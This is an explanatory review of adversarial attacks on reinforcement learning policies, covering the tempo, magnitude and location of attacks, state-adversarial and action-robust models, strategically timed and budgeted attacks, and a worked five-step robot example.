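# Modelling the tempo, magnitude and location of adversarial attacks on reinforcement learning policies

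## Background: attacking a trained policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Engineers have used the method for games, driving, robot control and managing power networks, usually with a neural network choosing the actions. A small, deliberate change to a neural network's input can produce a large change in its output. An adversarial attack on a trained agent exploits this weakness, or some other point of access, to make the agent behave badly while it is in use. Corrupting the data an agent learns from is a separate problem with its own literature.

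### How an agent decides

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. At each discrete time step, the agent is in some state s and picks an action a. The transition function gives the probability T(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′, and the reward function gives the agent's numerical reward for the move. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end.

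A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent picks its actions, so that π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s. The return is the total reward of an episode,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum. Training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

Many training algorithms work through the Q-value. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of attacks and of the defences built on them, give the equation that ties each Q-value to the ones that follow it:

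Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) ]

The outer sum runs over possible next states s′ and the inner one over the actions a′ available there. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, averaged over the possible next states and actions. A single Q-value is useful to an attacker because it includes an estimate of how one bad action would affect the rest of the episode. The action gap is the difference between the Q-value of the best action in a state and that of a worse one. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, a paper on attacks against communicating agents, write it as max(Q) − Q(a) and compute it from the victim's own network. A large gap marks a state where a mistake would greatly reduce the return, provided the victim's estimates are accurate.

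Real agents rarely observe the full state. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations X and a function O(x | s), the probability of observing x when the true state is s. In driving, for example, the agent might observe a camera image, while the state includes the positions and speeds of everything on the road. Strictly, the policy should use the whole history of observations, since one image may leave the state ambiguous, but Schott and colleagues write it as a function of the latest observation to simplify the notation.

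With several agents, the model becomes a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition in which all the agents choose at once, their joint action determines the probabilities of the next state, and each agent has its own reward function. If each agent also has only its own partial view, the model is a partially observable stochastic game.

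In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multi-agent systems, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) point out that an ordinary Markov decision process contains no adversary, and that a model in which all agents share one reward cannot represent a party that gains when the others fail. A stochastic game can, because it gives each agent its own reward. They nonetheless found that most papers on attacks used the plain Markov decision process, which left the attacker's choices outside the formal model.

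### Where an attacker can interfere

At each step, the state produces an observation, the policy turns the observation into an action, and the action moves the environment to its next state. An attacker can interfere at more than one point in this loop, and what the attack must achieve depends on the point.

The most studied attack changes the observation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker who adds a change δ to the observation o. The victim (the agent under attack) acts on o + δ, and the physical state evolves as it normally would after that action. A false observation therefore affects the rest of the episode only if it changes what the policy does, as Schott and colleagues note. An attacker who alters the action itself can change the next state without changing the policy's decision.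 If a car's policy picks one steering angle and the wheels receive another, the next state is different however the policy interpreted the camera image.

Agents that work in teams often exchange messages, and an attacker on the network between them can intercept and alter these messages. An attacker who controls a team member can instead send false ones. Standen and colleagues treat these as separate routes of attack because a defender may find it easier to distrust a message from an unfamiliar source than an altered message from a trusted one. They add that the usual reason for keeping a change small, that a person might notice it, may not apply if trained agents communicate in signals no human can read.

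In the survey's remaining route, an opponent acts in the shared world, without tampering with any of the victim's channels, and finds behaviour that the victim handles badly. Standen and colleagues consider this the most feasible route, because it requires only the ability to act, but also the least effective. Changing the reward after training does not help an attacker, because a policy that has stopped learning no longer uses it.

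Attacks are also limited by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the victim's architecture and parameters and can compute exactly how the network responds to any input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only outside evidence, such as the victim's behaviour, and often trains a substitute network, hoping that inputs that cause the substitute to fail will also work on the victim. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) offers some support for this approach, describing work by Behzadan and Munir in which harmful inputs transferred from one network architecture to another. The attack on robot controllers requires even less access to the victim. It needs only recordings of the task done safely, which another controller may have produced, and sends the victim no test queries.

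An attacker with white-box access can find small harmful changes to an observation with little computation. The attacker computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the observation, which gives the rate at which the loss, a measure of the victim's error, rises as each number in the observation changes. Shifting every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss gives a new observation, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L). Each number changes by at most ε, but the victim may still produce a different action.

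This recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which came from image classification. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, credits Huang and colleagues with first showing systematically that it also works on policies. Their attack altered the observation at every step and significantly degraded the performance of agents trained with three different algorithms.

An attack can change a victim's action without making the outcome worse. Standen and colleagues (2026) separate an attack's success, meaning that the victim's action changed, from its impact, meaning that performance fell. A well-trained agent may have several good routes to its goal, and pushing it from one to another barely reduces its performance. Attackers therefore have different aims. Some try to cause any departure from the normal action, while others try to minimize the victim's return or steer it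 into a particular situation, such as a crash.

### Tempo, magnitude and location

An image classifier's error on one picture does not affect the next picture, but a policy's action helps determine the next state. Perturbations therefore "compound along trajectories", as *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. The same perturbation can be trivial at one moment and disastrous at another, so an attacker chooses when to apply a perturbation as well as which one to apply.

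The tempo of an attack is which time steps the attacker targets and how often. A constant attack targets every step, while a timed attack targets only steps the attacker has chosen. The attack rate is the fraction of an episode's steps that are attacked, so attacking two steps in a five-step episode gives a rate of 0.4.

Magnitude is how far the attack may change an observation, message or action. The usual limit is a per-step cap, ε, on the size of any single change, which depends on the norm used to measure it. The attack on robot controllers caps the change to each number in the observation separately (the L∞ norm), whereas the 2026 paper on communication caps the straight-line distance between the true message and the altered one (the L² norm). If an attacker moves each of 100 numbers by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 under the L∞ norm and 1 under the L² norm. A cap in the raw units of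 one robot's sensors cannot carry over unchanged to another robot. An attack budget applies to the whole episode and may limit the number of strikes or the sum of their magnitudes.

Location is the loosest of the terms, because writers use it for several different things.

Location can mean the states at which the attacker strikes. This sense overlaps with tempo, because an attacker who strikes whenever the victim reaches a certain junction also determines when the attacks happen. The 2026 framework of Standen and colleagues includes this overlap, since its tempo function takes a state and returns the probability of an attack there.

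A target state is a state the attacker wants to steer the victim into. It can be far from the states in which the attack takes place. For example, an attacker might tamper with a car's camera at a series of harmless junctions to steer the car into a dead end much later.

Location can also mean the part of an observation that the attacker changes, which is more clearly called scope. A rotated camera alters the whole image, while a sticker on a road sign alters only a small patch, though perhaps drastically. An attack can therefore be tightly limited in scope but not in magnitude, or the reverse.

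When there are several agents, location includes the choice of which agent to attack. In a team that communicates, an attacker may corrupt a message that every member receives, or only the messages that reach one member. In the second case, the attacker chooses both the agent and the messages, and the 2026 framework has a separate function for each choice.

### A robot with five steps

A small example illustrates these choices. A robot takes five steps, and at each step its policy picks a right or a wrong action. A right action gives a reward of 1 and a wrong action gives 0. At step 3, the robot is on a bridge, and a wrong action instead gives −10 and ends the episode. Without an attack, the policy always picks the right action, so the undiscounted return is 5. The attacker must change the observation by at least the amount in the last column to force a wrong action.

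| Step | Right action | Wrong action | Change needed to force a wrong action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 (bridge) | 1 | −10, episode ends | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

At step 1, the robot's expected return is 5 if it acts correctly and 4 if it errs once and then recovers, so the action gap is 1. The gap is also 1 at steps 2, 4 and 5. On the bridge, which is the state under attack, a correct action leads to 3 more points (one now and two later) and a wrong one leads to −10, a gap of 13. One forced error there, at step 3, makes the robot fall, which is the target state, and reduces its return from 5 to 1 + 1 − 10 = −8.

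The sizes in the last column matter only when magnitude is being considered. Otherwise, the attacker can force any action at any step.

### What the frameworks disagree about

In their 2023 survey, Standen, Kim and Szabo identified the lack of detail about tempo, magnitude and location as a gap in existing frameworks. Approaches to filling it differ first on whether to model timing at all. If the attacker strikes at every step, only the strength of the strikes remains to be modelled, and the analysis is simpler and arguably more cautious. If strikes are scarce, the attacker's main problem is choosing when to strike, and the framework has to include the reason for the scarcity: a fixed number of strikes per episode, the risk of detection, or limited physical access to the victim.

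There is a similar dispute about how to limit the attacker's strength. A limit of one strike per episode leaves the robot vulnerable on the bridge. A cap of 0.2 per step makes the bridge safe however often the attacker strikes, but leaves every other step open to attack. Both are reasonable ways to describe a limited attacker, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the bridge, which is the step that matters most. The frameworks differ most on whether tempo, magnitude and location can be set independently or whether an attacker has to choose them together.

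## Fixed timing: attacks at every step or at random

In most models of attacks on policies, the attacker cannot choose when to attack. It either interferes at every step or controls steps selected at random. This assumption comes partly from image classification, where there is no timing to model. It also has a mathematical justification, because the worst attack that can strike at every step does at least as much harm as any timed attack with the same per-step cap.

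### From single images to every frame of a game

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to policies for four Atari games: Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each policy received the last four frames, reduced to 84 × 84 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, and returned a weighting over the possible actions.

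An attack on a classifier measures error against the image's correct label. Game frames have no such label, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the policy already played well and treated its preferred action as correct. Their attack shifted the pixels in the direction that most weakened the policy's preference for that action.

With a cap of ε = 0.001 on the change to each pixel, the attack in many cases cut the return by half or more. This cap is about a quarter of the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image can record. Huang and colleagues also capped the sum of all the changes (the L¹ norm) at ε times the number of input values. With 28,224 values and ε = 0.001, the sum is about 28, enough to turn some 28 pixels from black to white. For the same ε, these concentrated changes did the most damage. In Pong, one such attack drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy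 missed the real ball.

This attack handles each input separately, so the same four frames would receive the same perturbation early or late in a game. It also weakens the policy's preferred action whether the alternative is harmless or loses the game. Huang and colleagues had built a constant attack, but the mathematical argument for ignoring timing holds only for the worst possible constant attack, which theirs was not.

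### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalises constant attacks on observations as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. This extends the ordinary Markov decision process with a set B(s) for each state s, containing the states that the attacker may show the victim in place of s. The attacker is a function ν that picks a state from B(s), and the victim acts on ν(s).

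The set B(s) represents magnitude. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it contains every state within ε of s under the L∞ norm. The model has no term for tempo. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and never changes, so the victim receives the same false state whenever it returns to a given true state.

For a victim with a fixed policy π, the value of each state under the worst such attack satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

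V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. The false state ŝ affects only the policy's choice of action, while the reward and next state depend on the true state s. The attacker picks the ŝ that minimizes the immediate reward plus the discounted future value V(s′), which already allows for attacks at every later step. This attack accounts fully for later consequences, unlike the attack on Atari frames.

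Zhang and colleagues prove that the equation has exactly one solution. A program can converge on it from any guess by repeatedly applying the right-hand side, because each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. The proof treats the attacker's problem, with π fixed, as an ordinary Markov decision process in which the actions are the false states in B(s) and the reward is the negative of the victim's reward. Every such process with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and memoryless, so there is a worst attack of this form. The attacker can therefore be trained by reinforcement learning, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposes training an attacker and a victim in alternation.

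In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show with a small example that this can fail under attack. The example has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move", where moving leads from state 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The agent receives a reward of 1 for moving out of state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so the highest possible value is 100. The attacker may present any state as any other.

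| Policy | Value under attack from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the top row is perfect without an attack, but an attacker can make it worthless by causing it to choose wrongly every time. The coin-tossing policy ignores what it observes, so a false observation cannot affect it. Under attack, it beats every deterministic policy from state 1. No policy is best from all three states under attack, because a policy can earn 100 from state 2 only if it stays whatever it observes, and such a policy never leaves state 1.

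This negative result depends on requiring one policy to be best from every starting state. With finitely many states and a single known starting state, a best memoryless policy exists, although a different starting state may call for a different policy. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* describes work by Li and colleagues that limits B(s) to false states that do not change the best action. One robust policy is then optimal from every starting state, and it is the same as the ordinary optimal policy. The three-state example breaks this condition because the best actions in states 1 and 2 differ. The condition is plausible when ε is small and neighbouring states usually call for the same action, but an attacker need not limit itself to such false states.

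Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on how much value an attack can destroy. The loss is at most C · D. Here D is the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities for a true state and for a permitted false one (the greatest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions), and

C = 2 [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · max |R|

This formula can greatly overstate the damage an attacker can do. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, C is 19,802, although no policy can earn more than 100, so the limit is informative only if D is below about half a percent. It is mainly useful as a reason to train policies whose actions change little when their observations do.

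### Attacks on actions: a capped change or a random takeover

Attacks that control the agent's actions require a different model. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) proposes two, each with a single parameter α between 0 and 1.

In the noisy version, the attacker acts at every step, and the environment receives a blend of the victim's action b and the attacker's action b̄:

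a = (1 − α)b + αb̄

Suppose steering ranges from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and α is 0.1. If the victim steers straight ahead and the attacker chooses full left, the wheels turn to −0.1. α caps the size of the change, so this version models magnitude but not tempo.

In the probabilistic version, the attacker takes over completely with probability α at each step, and otherwise the victim acts undisturbed:

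π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α)π(a | s) + απ̄(a | s)

Here π̄ is the attacker's policy. The attacker may choose any action when in control but cannot choose when that happens, so the tempo is fixed at an average attack rate of α. Tessler and colleagues compare the probabilistic version to a sudden push and the noisy version to a steady force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than expected.

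Random takeover is easier to analyse. Tessler and colleagues prove that some deterministic, memoryless policy is always optimal under random takeover, whereas in the noisy version, which blends the two parties' actions, the victim may need to randomize. Judging from the formulas, this is because only one party acts at each step under random takeover, so the step's value is a weighted sum of two separate terms and neither party gains by guessing the other's move. When actions are blended, an attacker who can predict the victim's action can choose the one that best spoils it, so the victim can protect itself by being unpredictable.

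A later paper, *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023), describes an attacker who takes over with probability "at most" ρ. The option to take over less often gives the attacker no new power, because an attacker in control could already avoid interfering by copying the victim's action.

Tessler and colleagues tested both versions as training methods in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They trained a victim network and an attacker network together, tried values of α from 0.01 to 0.2 on a one-legged hopping robot, and then changed the robot's mass. Performance peaked with α between 0.1 and 0.15 under random takeover, but they found no clear relation between α and performance for blended actions. With the chosen settings, both versions beat ordinary training on most of the other simulated tasks, even without any disturbance. The exception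 they discuss is a pole-balancing task, where training with random takeover did worse than ordinary training. One of their explanations is that the attacker was too strong for the victim to learn the task.

These tests used altered masses and randomly chosen actions rather than deliberate attacks, so they support α more as a training aid than as a description of a real attacker.

Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, arrived at nearly the same model from a concern with systems such as power grids, where control may occasionally fail or fall into hostile hands. They write the probability of losing control as ϰ and replace the value of the next state in ordinary Q-learning with

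V(s) = (1 − ϰ) max Q(s, a) + ϰ min Q(s, a)

The agent learns as if the worst available action will replace its own with probability ϰ. It does not need to experience an attack during training. Klima and colleagues prove that learning converges for any fixed ϰ, and that it converges to the ordinary optimal values if ϰ shrinks to zero.

They tested the method on two grids. In one, an agent walks beside a cliff, losing 1 point per move and 100 for a fall. In the other, two agents jointly steer a robot around puddles, with the same penalties. After training, they attacked the policies with probabilities from 0.001 to 0.2 per state. On the puddle grid, their version of Q-learning outperformed the standard methods across the whole range. At a probability of 0.001, it chose a route as short as the ordinary one but farther from the puddles. Its advantage was small on the cliff grid, which had fewer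 safe routes. Agents trained with ϰ = 0.1 still did better than the standard methods in most cases when the true probability was different. An approximate guess at the attack rate may therefore be good enough, as long as the attacks are random.

In the two-agent model, chance also determines the location of the attack, since each agent loses control with probability ϰ/2 and they never both lose it at the same time.

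Klima and colleagues' general definition lets the probability of losing control depend on the state, but they replace it with a constant to simplify the model. Tessler and colleagues mention a state-dependent α(s) only in their closing discussion. Such a function would have the same form as the tempo function in the 2026 framework of Standen and colleagues, except that the attacker would not choose it.

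### The robot under fixed timing

The five-step robot from the previous section shows how much the two kinds of fixed timing can differ. As before, the attacker can force any action. The table gives the expected return from each step onward, calculated backwards from the end of the episode.

| From step | No attack | Constant attack | Random forcing, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | 1.68 |
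| 2 | 4 | −10 | 0.88 |
| 3 (bridge) | 3 | −10 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Under constant attack, the robot earns nothing at steps 1 and 2 and then falls, for a return of −10. Under random forcing, it acts correctly on the bridge with probability 0.8, earning 1 point there and an expected 1.6 afterwards, and falls with probability 0.2. The expected value at the bridge is therefore 0.8 × 2.6 − 0.2 × 10 = 0.08, and the two earlier steps add 0.8 each, for a total of 1.68.

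### Why constant attack bounds timed attack

The main argument for ignoring timing applies to any timed attacker with a given per-step cap. The victim receives a false state from B(s) at the steps under attack and the true state s at all other steps. The argument requires s itself to belong to B(s), so that leaving the state unchanged is permitted. This holds whenever B(s) contains everything within ε of s.

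The victim then receives a member of B(s) at every step, whether or not the timed attacker strikes. An attacker who is free to act at every step could produce exactly the same observations by choosing "no change" wherever the timed attacker holds back. Every timed attack is therefore also open to the constant attacker. The minimum over a larger set of attacks cannot be higher than the minimum over a smaller one, so

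worst return under constant attack ≤ worst return under timed attack ≤ return without attack

Zhang and colleagues consider only attackers who respond to the current state, but the worst such attack also bounds the harm from timed attackers with memory, such as those who count past strikes. The attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process, in which memory brings no advantage. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves the matching result for attackers who manipulate transition probabilities instead of observations. Against a memoryless policy, an attacker who varies the attack over time and uses the full history does no more harm than one who always makes the same choice in the same state, provided the limits on the attack apply to each state separately. If the victim has a memory, the state must include its contents.

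The same reasoning covers blended actions when the victim's policy is deterministic, since the attacker can leave an action unchanged by copying it, but it does not cover random takeover. With α = 0.2, the robot is forced into about one error per episode, and its expected return is 1.68. An attacker who can choose where to force a single error does so on the bridge, which reduces the return to −8. A policy that performs well under random attacks may therefore do very badly against the same number of attacks at chosen points.

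### What the bound requires

The bound comes from a constant attack in which the attacker may act at every step but can also choose "no change". An attacker who must act at every step can do less harm than a timed one. Suppose that a wrong action at step 1 made the robot turn back, ending the episode with a return of 0. An attacker who forced an error at every opportunity would achieve only that, whereas one who left step 1 alone and forced errors at steps 2 and 3 would reduce the return to 1 + 0 − 10 = −9.

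The argument also requires both attackers to have the same cap. With a cap of 0.2, a constant attacker can force errors at every step except the bridge, leaving the robot with a return of 1. With a cap of 0.3, a timed attacker can attack only at the bridge and bring the return down to −8. The argument therefore does not apply to an attacker who attacks less often in exchange for making stronger attacks.

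The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the constant attack must be the exact worst case. Researchers cannot search B(s) completely for a neural network with many inputs, so they rely on approximate attacks, and the approximation can affect the result more than anything else in the experiment. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports how one ordinarily trained hopping robot performed under several attacks with the same cap, ε = 0.075.

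| How the attacker chooses the change | Average return |
|---|---|
| No attack | 3,081 |
| At random | 2,923 |
| To lower a value estimate from the victim's training | 2,035 |
| To change the victim's action as much as possible | 1,763 |
| To lower a value estimate learned specially for the attack | 756 |
| With an attacker trained by reinforcement learning | 79 |

Someone who tested only random noise would conclude that the robot was almost immune. Even the last row may not show the lowest possible return. On a simulated four-legged robot in the same study, the attacker trained by reinforcement learning reduced the return to −1,398, but another attack, PA-AD, reduced it to −3,107. A measured return under constant attack shows only that the worst case is at least that bad, so a timed attack could do more harm than a published constant attack without contradicting the proof.

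In some experiments, choosing when to attack could not have lowered the agent's score any further. Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary Pong agent that won every game 21–0, allowing changes of at most one brightness level in 255. The agent then lost every game 0–21, the lowest possible score.

### Why fixed timing is convenient

A memoryless attacker keeps the mathematics simple. The equation of Zhang and colleagues needs only one value per state, because the attacker's options in a state are the same however the victim got there. With a limit on the number of strikes, one value per state would no longer be enough, because the best attack would depend on how many strikes remained. Some other limits that link different states make the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that finding the worst case for a fixed policy can then be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of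 problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Schott and colleagues explain that researchers often assume separate limits for each state and action because this makes the worst case tractable.

Klima and colleagues averaged over who is in control for a similar reason. They note that including this information in the state would double the number of states.

The memoryless model also covers timed attacks whose timing rule depends only on the current state, such as "strike when the action gap exceeds 5". Zhang and colleagues accordingly include an existing timed attack among those that fit their assumption. The model has no separate term for timing, which is implicit in the states where ν(s) differs from s.

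Fixed timing also suits certification, which means proving that no permitted change can alter an action. If a defender can prove this for every state the victim visits, the policy is safe from both constant and timed attacks, so the defender need not predict when an attack will come. But such proofs are hard to obtain, and Zhang and colleagues could not certify any actions of ordinarily trained agents on Pong, Freeway or Bank Heist.

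Finally, the attack is easy to report with one number. A paper can state ε for each task and list the returns, without specifying how often the attacker strikes or how it picks the moment. Zhang and colleagues used 0.075 for the hopping robot, 0.05 for a walking one and 1/255 for Atari games. Reporting is less simple than it seems, because ε varies between papers even for the same task. For the four-legged robot, Zhang and colleagues used 0.2 and the later comparison of attacks used 0.15.

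### Loose bounds and cautious policies

The main objection to fixed timing is that a valid bound can be too pessimistic to be useful, depending on the task. For the robot with the bridge, constant attack gives −10 and the best single strike gives −8, so the bound is close even for an attacker who can strike only once. If the bridge were an ordinary step, constant attack would give 0 and a single strike would give 4, so the bound would be far too pessimistic. Constant attack is therefore a good stand-in for a rare attack when one moment accounts for most of the possible damage, but not when the damage builds up evenly over many steps.

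Training against an unrealistically powerful attacker may also produce a policy that gives up too much reward. Schott and colleagues point out that if the set of permitted disturbances is extremely large, training eventually leads to a policy that chooses every action with equal probability. The coin-tossing policy in the three-state example is one such policy. It is immune to attack, but when there is no attack it earns only half as much as the best policy.

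There is some evidence from larger tasks that planning for constant attack can make a policy worse in normal use, though it does not always do so. In the comparison of attacks on simulated robots, policies trained against the strongest constant attacker earned between 32% and 72% less than ordinary policies when nobody was attacking. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* attributes the loss mainly to the training process, which tends to get stuck at safe but mediocre policies, and argues that better ones exist. When Zhang and colleagues penalized policies for changing their actions under small perturbations, a simulated humanoid's return without attacks rose from about 5,271 to 6,624.

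The risk of excessive caution is clearest when a safe alternative exists. Suppose the five-step robot could take a detour that avoids the bridge and earns a total of 1, whatever the attacker does. The bridge route is worth 5 without an attack and −10 under constant attack, so a designer who plans for constant attack would choose the detour. If forced errors come at random with α = 0.2, the bridge route is worth 1.68 and is the better choice. But if the attacker can choose the moment, a single forced error reduces the bridge route's value to −8, and the designer who planned for constant attack was right to choose the detour.

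## A limited number of attacks at chosen moments

Some frameworks let the attacker choose when to attack, within an attack budget that is usually a maximum number of strikes. They calculate how much harm the attacker can do by using this budget well.

The main argument for this approach is that some moments are far more dangerous than others. *Less is More* (Fan, Lei and colleagues, 2024) points out that a car turning left across oncoming traffic is at risk mainly during the few seconds it is crossing the junction. Attacks made while the car is still approaching do little harm and give the defender more chances to notice them. Measuring the return under constant attack also does not show which moments caused the damage, so it does little to help a designer decide when a policy needs a second check.

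### The strategically-timed attack

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wrote the problem down at about the time that Huang and colleagues were attacking Atari policies at every step. For an episode of L steps, their attacker chooses a perturbation δ and a yes-or-no variable b for each step:

minimize the expected return R(s̄₁, …, s̄_L)

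where s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ, each bₜ is 0 or 1, and b₁ + … + b_L ≤ Γ

The victim sees the true state when bₜ = 0 and the altered state when bₜ = 1. Lin and colleagues assume that the attack budget, Γ, is much smaller than L.

Lin and colleagues judged the problem too hard to solve directly because its size grows exponentially with L, so they used a rule of thumb instead. The problem is a mixed-integer program, in which some variables are whole numbers and others are continuous, and such programs are difficult in general. An episode of 30 steps has 2³⁰ possible patterns of attack, more than a billion. A limit of three attacks reduces this to 4,526, but the attacker must still choose the perturbations, and each observation depends on everything that happened before it.

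Their rule, the strategically-timed attack, is to strike when the victim strongly prefers one action to another. For a policy that gives probabilities directly, the strength of preference in state s is

preference(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

and the attacker strikes whenever this is at least β, a threshold fixed in advance. If the victim computes Q-values instead, the attacker first converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e^(Q/T). The temperature T was 1 in the experiments. Each strike aims to make the victim take its least preferred action. In Pong, a strike just before the ball reached the paddle made the victim move the wrong way and miss. A strike when the ball was far away had no effect on the score.

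Lin and colleagues tested the rule on Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command, using victims trained by two standard algorithms. They varied β to change the attack rate. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the reward as much as attacking all of them. This early result, now mainly of historical interest, showed that many of the steps in a constant attack did not need to be attacked, although a quarter of all steps is still far more than a handful.

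For the five-step robot with T = 1, the Q-values give a preference of 0.46 at the ordinary steps and more than 0.9999 on the bridge, so under the rule any β between those values leads to a single strike, in the right place. But the preference depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the preference at the ordinary steps above 0.999 as well, although the best moment to strike would be the same. The version of the rule for policies that give probabilities directly would not distinguish the bridge from the other steps, because the robot always picks the right action and so its preference is 1 at every step.

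β also does not enforce the budget. Lin and colleagues note that it is related to Γ, but the number of strikes depends on how often the victim's preference happens to exceed the threshold. Later researchers have proposed other timing rules, which differ mainly in how they predict the damage.

### Adding the remaining attacks to the state

Finding an exact solution does not require checking every pattern of attack. An attacker with two strikes left in a given state has the same options regardless of how it used the earlier ones, so past strikes affect the solution only by reducing the number left.

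Let k be the number of attacks the attacker has left, and let the pair (s, k) be the state of the attacker's problem. The true state s changes as before, while k falls by one after each attack and otherwise stays the same. The next pair therefore depends only on the current pair and the current choices, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

Let V(s, k) be the lowest expected return that the attacker can force from s onward with k strikes left. With none left, the victim acts undisturbed, and V(s, 0) is the ordinary value of its policy. With at least one left, the attacker can wait or strike:

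wait = Σ π(a | s) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, k) ]

strike = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) Σ T(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′, k − 1) ]

V(s, k) = min(wait, strike)

If the attacker waits, the victim acts on the true state and the attacker keeps all k strikes. If it strikes, the victim acts on the false state ŝ and the attacker has k − 1 left. The second line is the state-adversarial equation of Zhang and colleagues with the number of remaining strikes added.

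Working backwards from step 5 gives the values for the five-step robot, where a strike can force any action. Each entry is the return from that step onward.

| From step | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (bridge) | 3 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 4 | −9 | −10 | −10 |
| 1 | 5 | −8 | −9 | −10 |

At step 1, an attacker with one strike left can wait or strike. Waiting gives the robot 1 point and leads to step 2 with the strike still available, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. Striking takes away the robot's point but leaves it safe afterwards, for a total of 0 + 4 = 4. The attacker therefore waits at both step 1 and step 2, then strikes on the bridge. With a second strike, it can also take away the point at step 1 or step 2, and with a third, it can take away both. The return is then −10, the same as under constant attack, so further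 strikes would add nothing. The model therefore covers both no attack (k = 0) and constant attack (k as large as the number of steps).

The table also gives the threshold that a timing rule should use. At step 1, a strike immediately takes 1 point from the robot. Keeping the last strike for later is worth 13 points to the attacker, the difference between 4 and −9 in the row for step 2. Keeping the second of two strikes is worth 1 point, so the attacker is indifferent between striking now and waiting, and keeping the third of three is worth nothing. The right threshold therefore depends on the step and the number of strikes left, whereas β is fixed. In control theory, *Optimal control in the presence of an intelligent jammer with limited actions* gives a related result, that a threshold policy at each decision step is the best strategy for a jammer who can interrupt communication between a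 controller and a machine only a limited number of times.

### From exact values to learned timing

The recursion removes the exponential growth with L that was a problem for Lin and colleagues. It requires one value for each combination of state, step and remaining count, or 20 values in the table above. But it does not reduce the number of states, and an Atari game has far too many possible screens to list, so for large problems the attacker has to learn an approximation.

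Fan and colleagues did this for driving in 2024. They restated the problem with Γ and trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, adding the number of attacks remaining and the victim's intended action to the attacker's observations. At each step, the attacker chose whether to attack and which acceleration or braking command to induce. They rewarded it only for collisions instead of reversing the victim's reward, because the victim also earned reward for speed and the attacker might have learned only to slow the car down.

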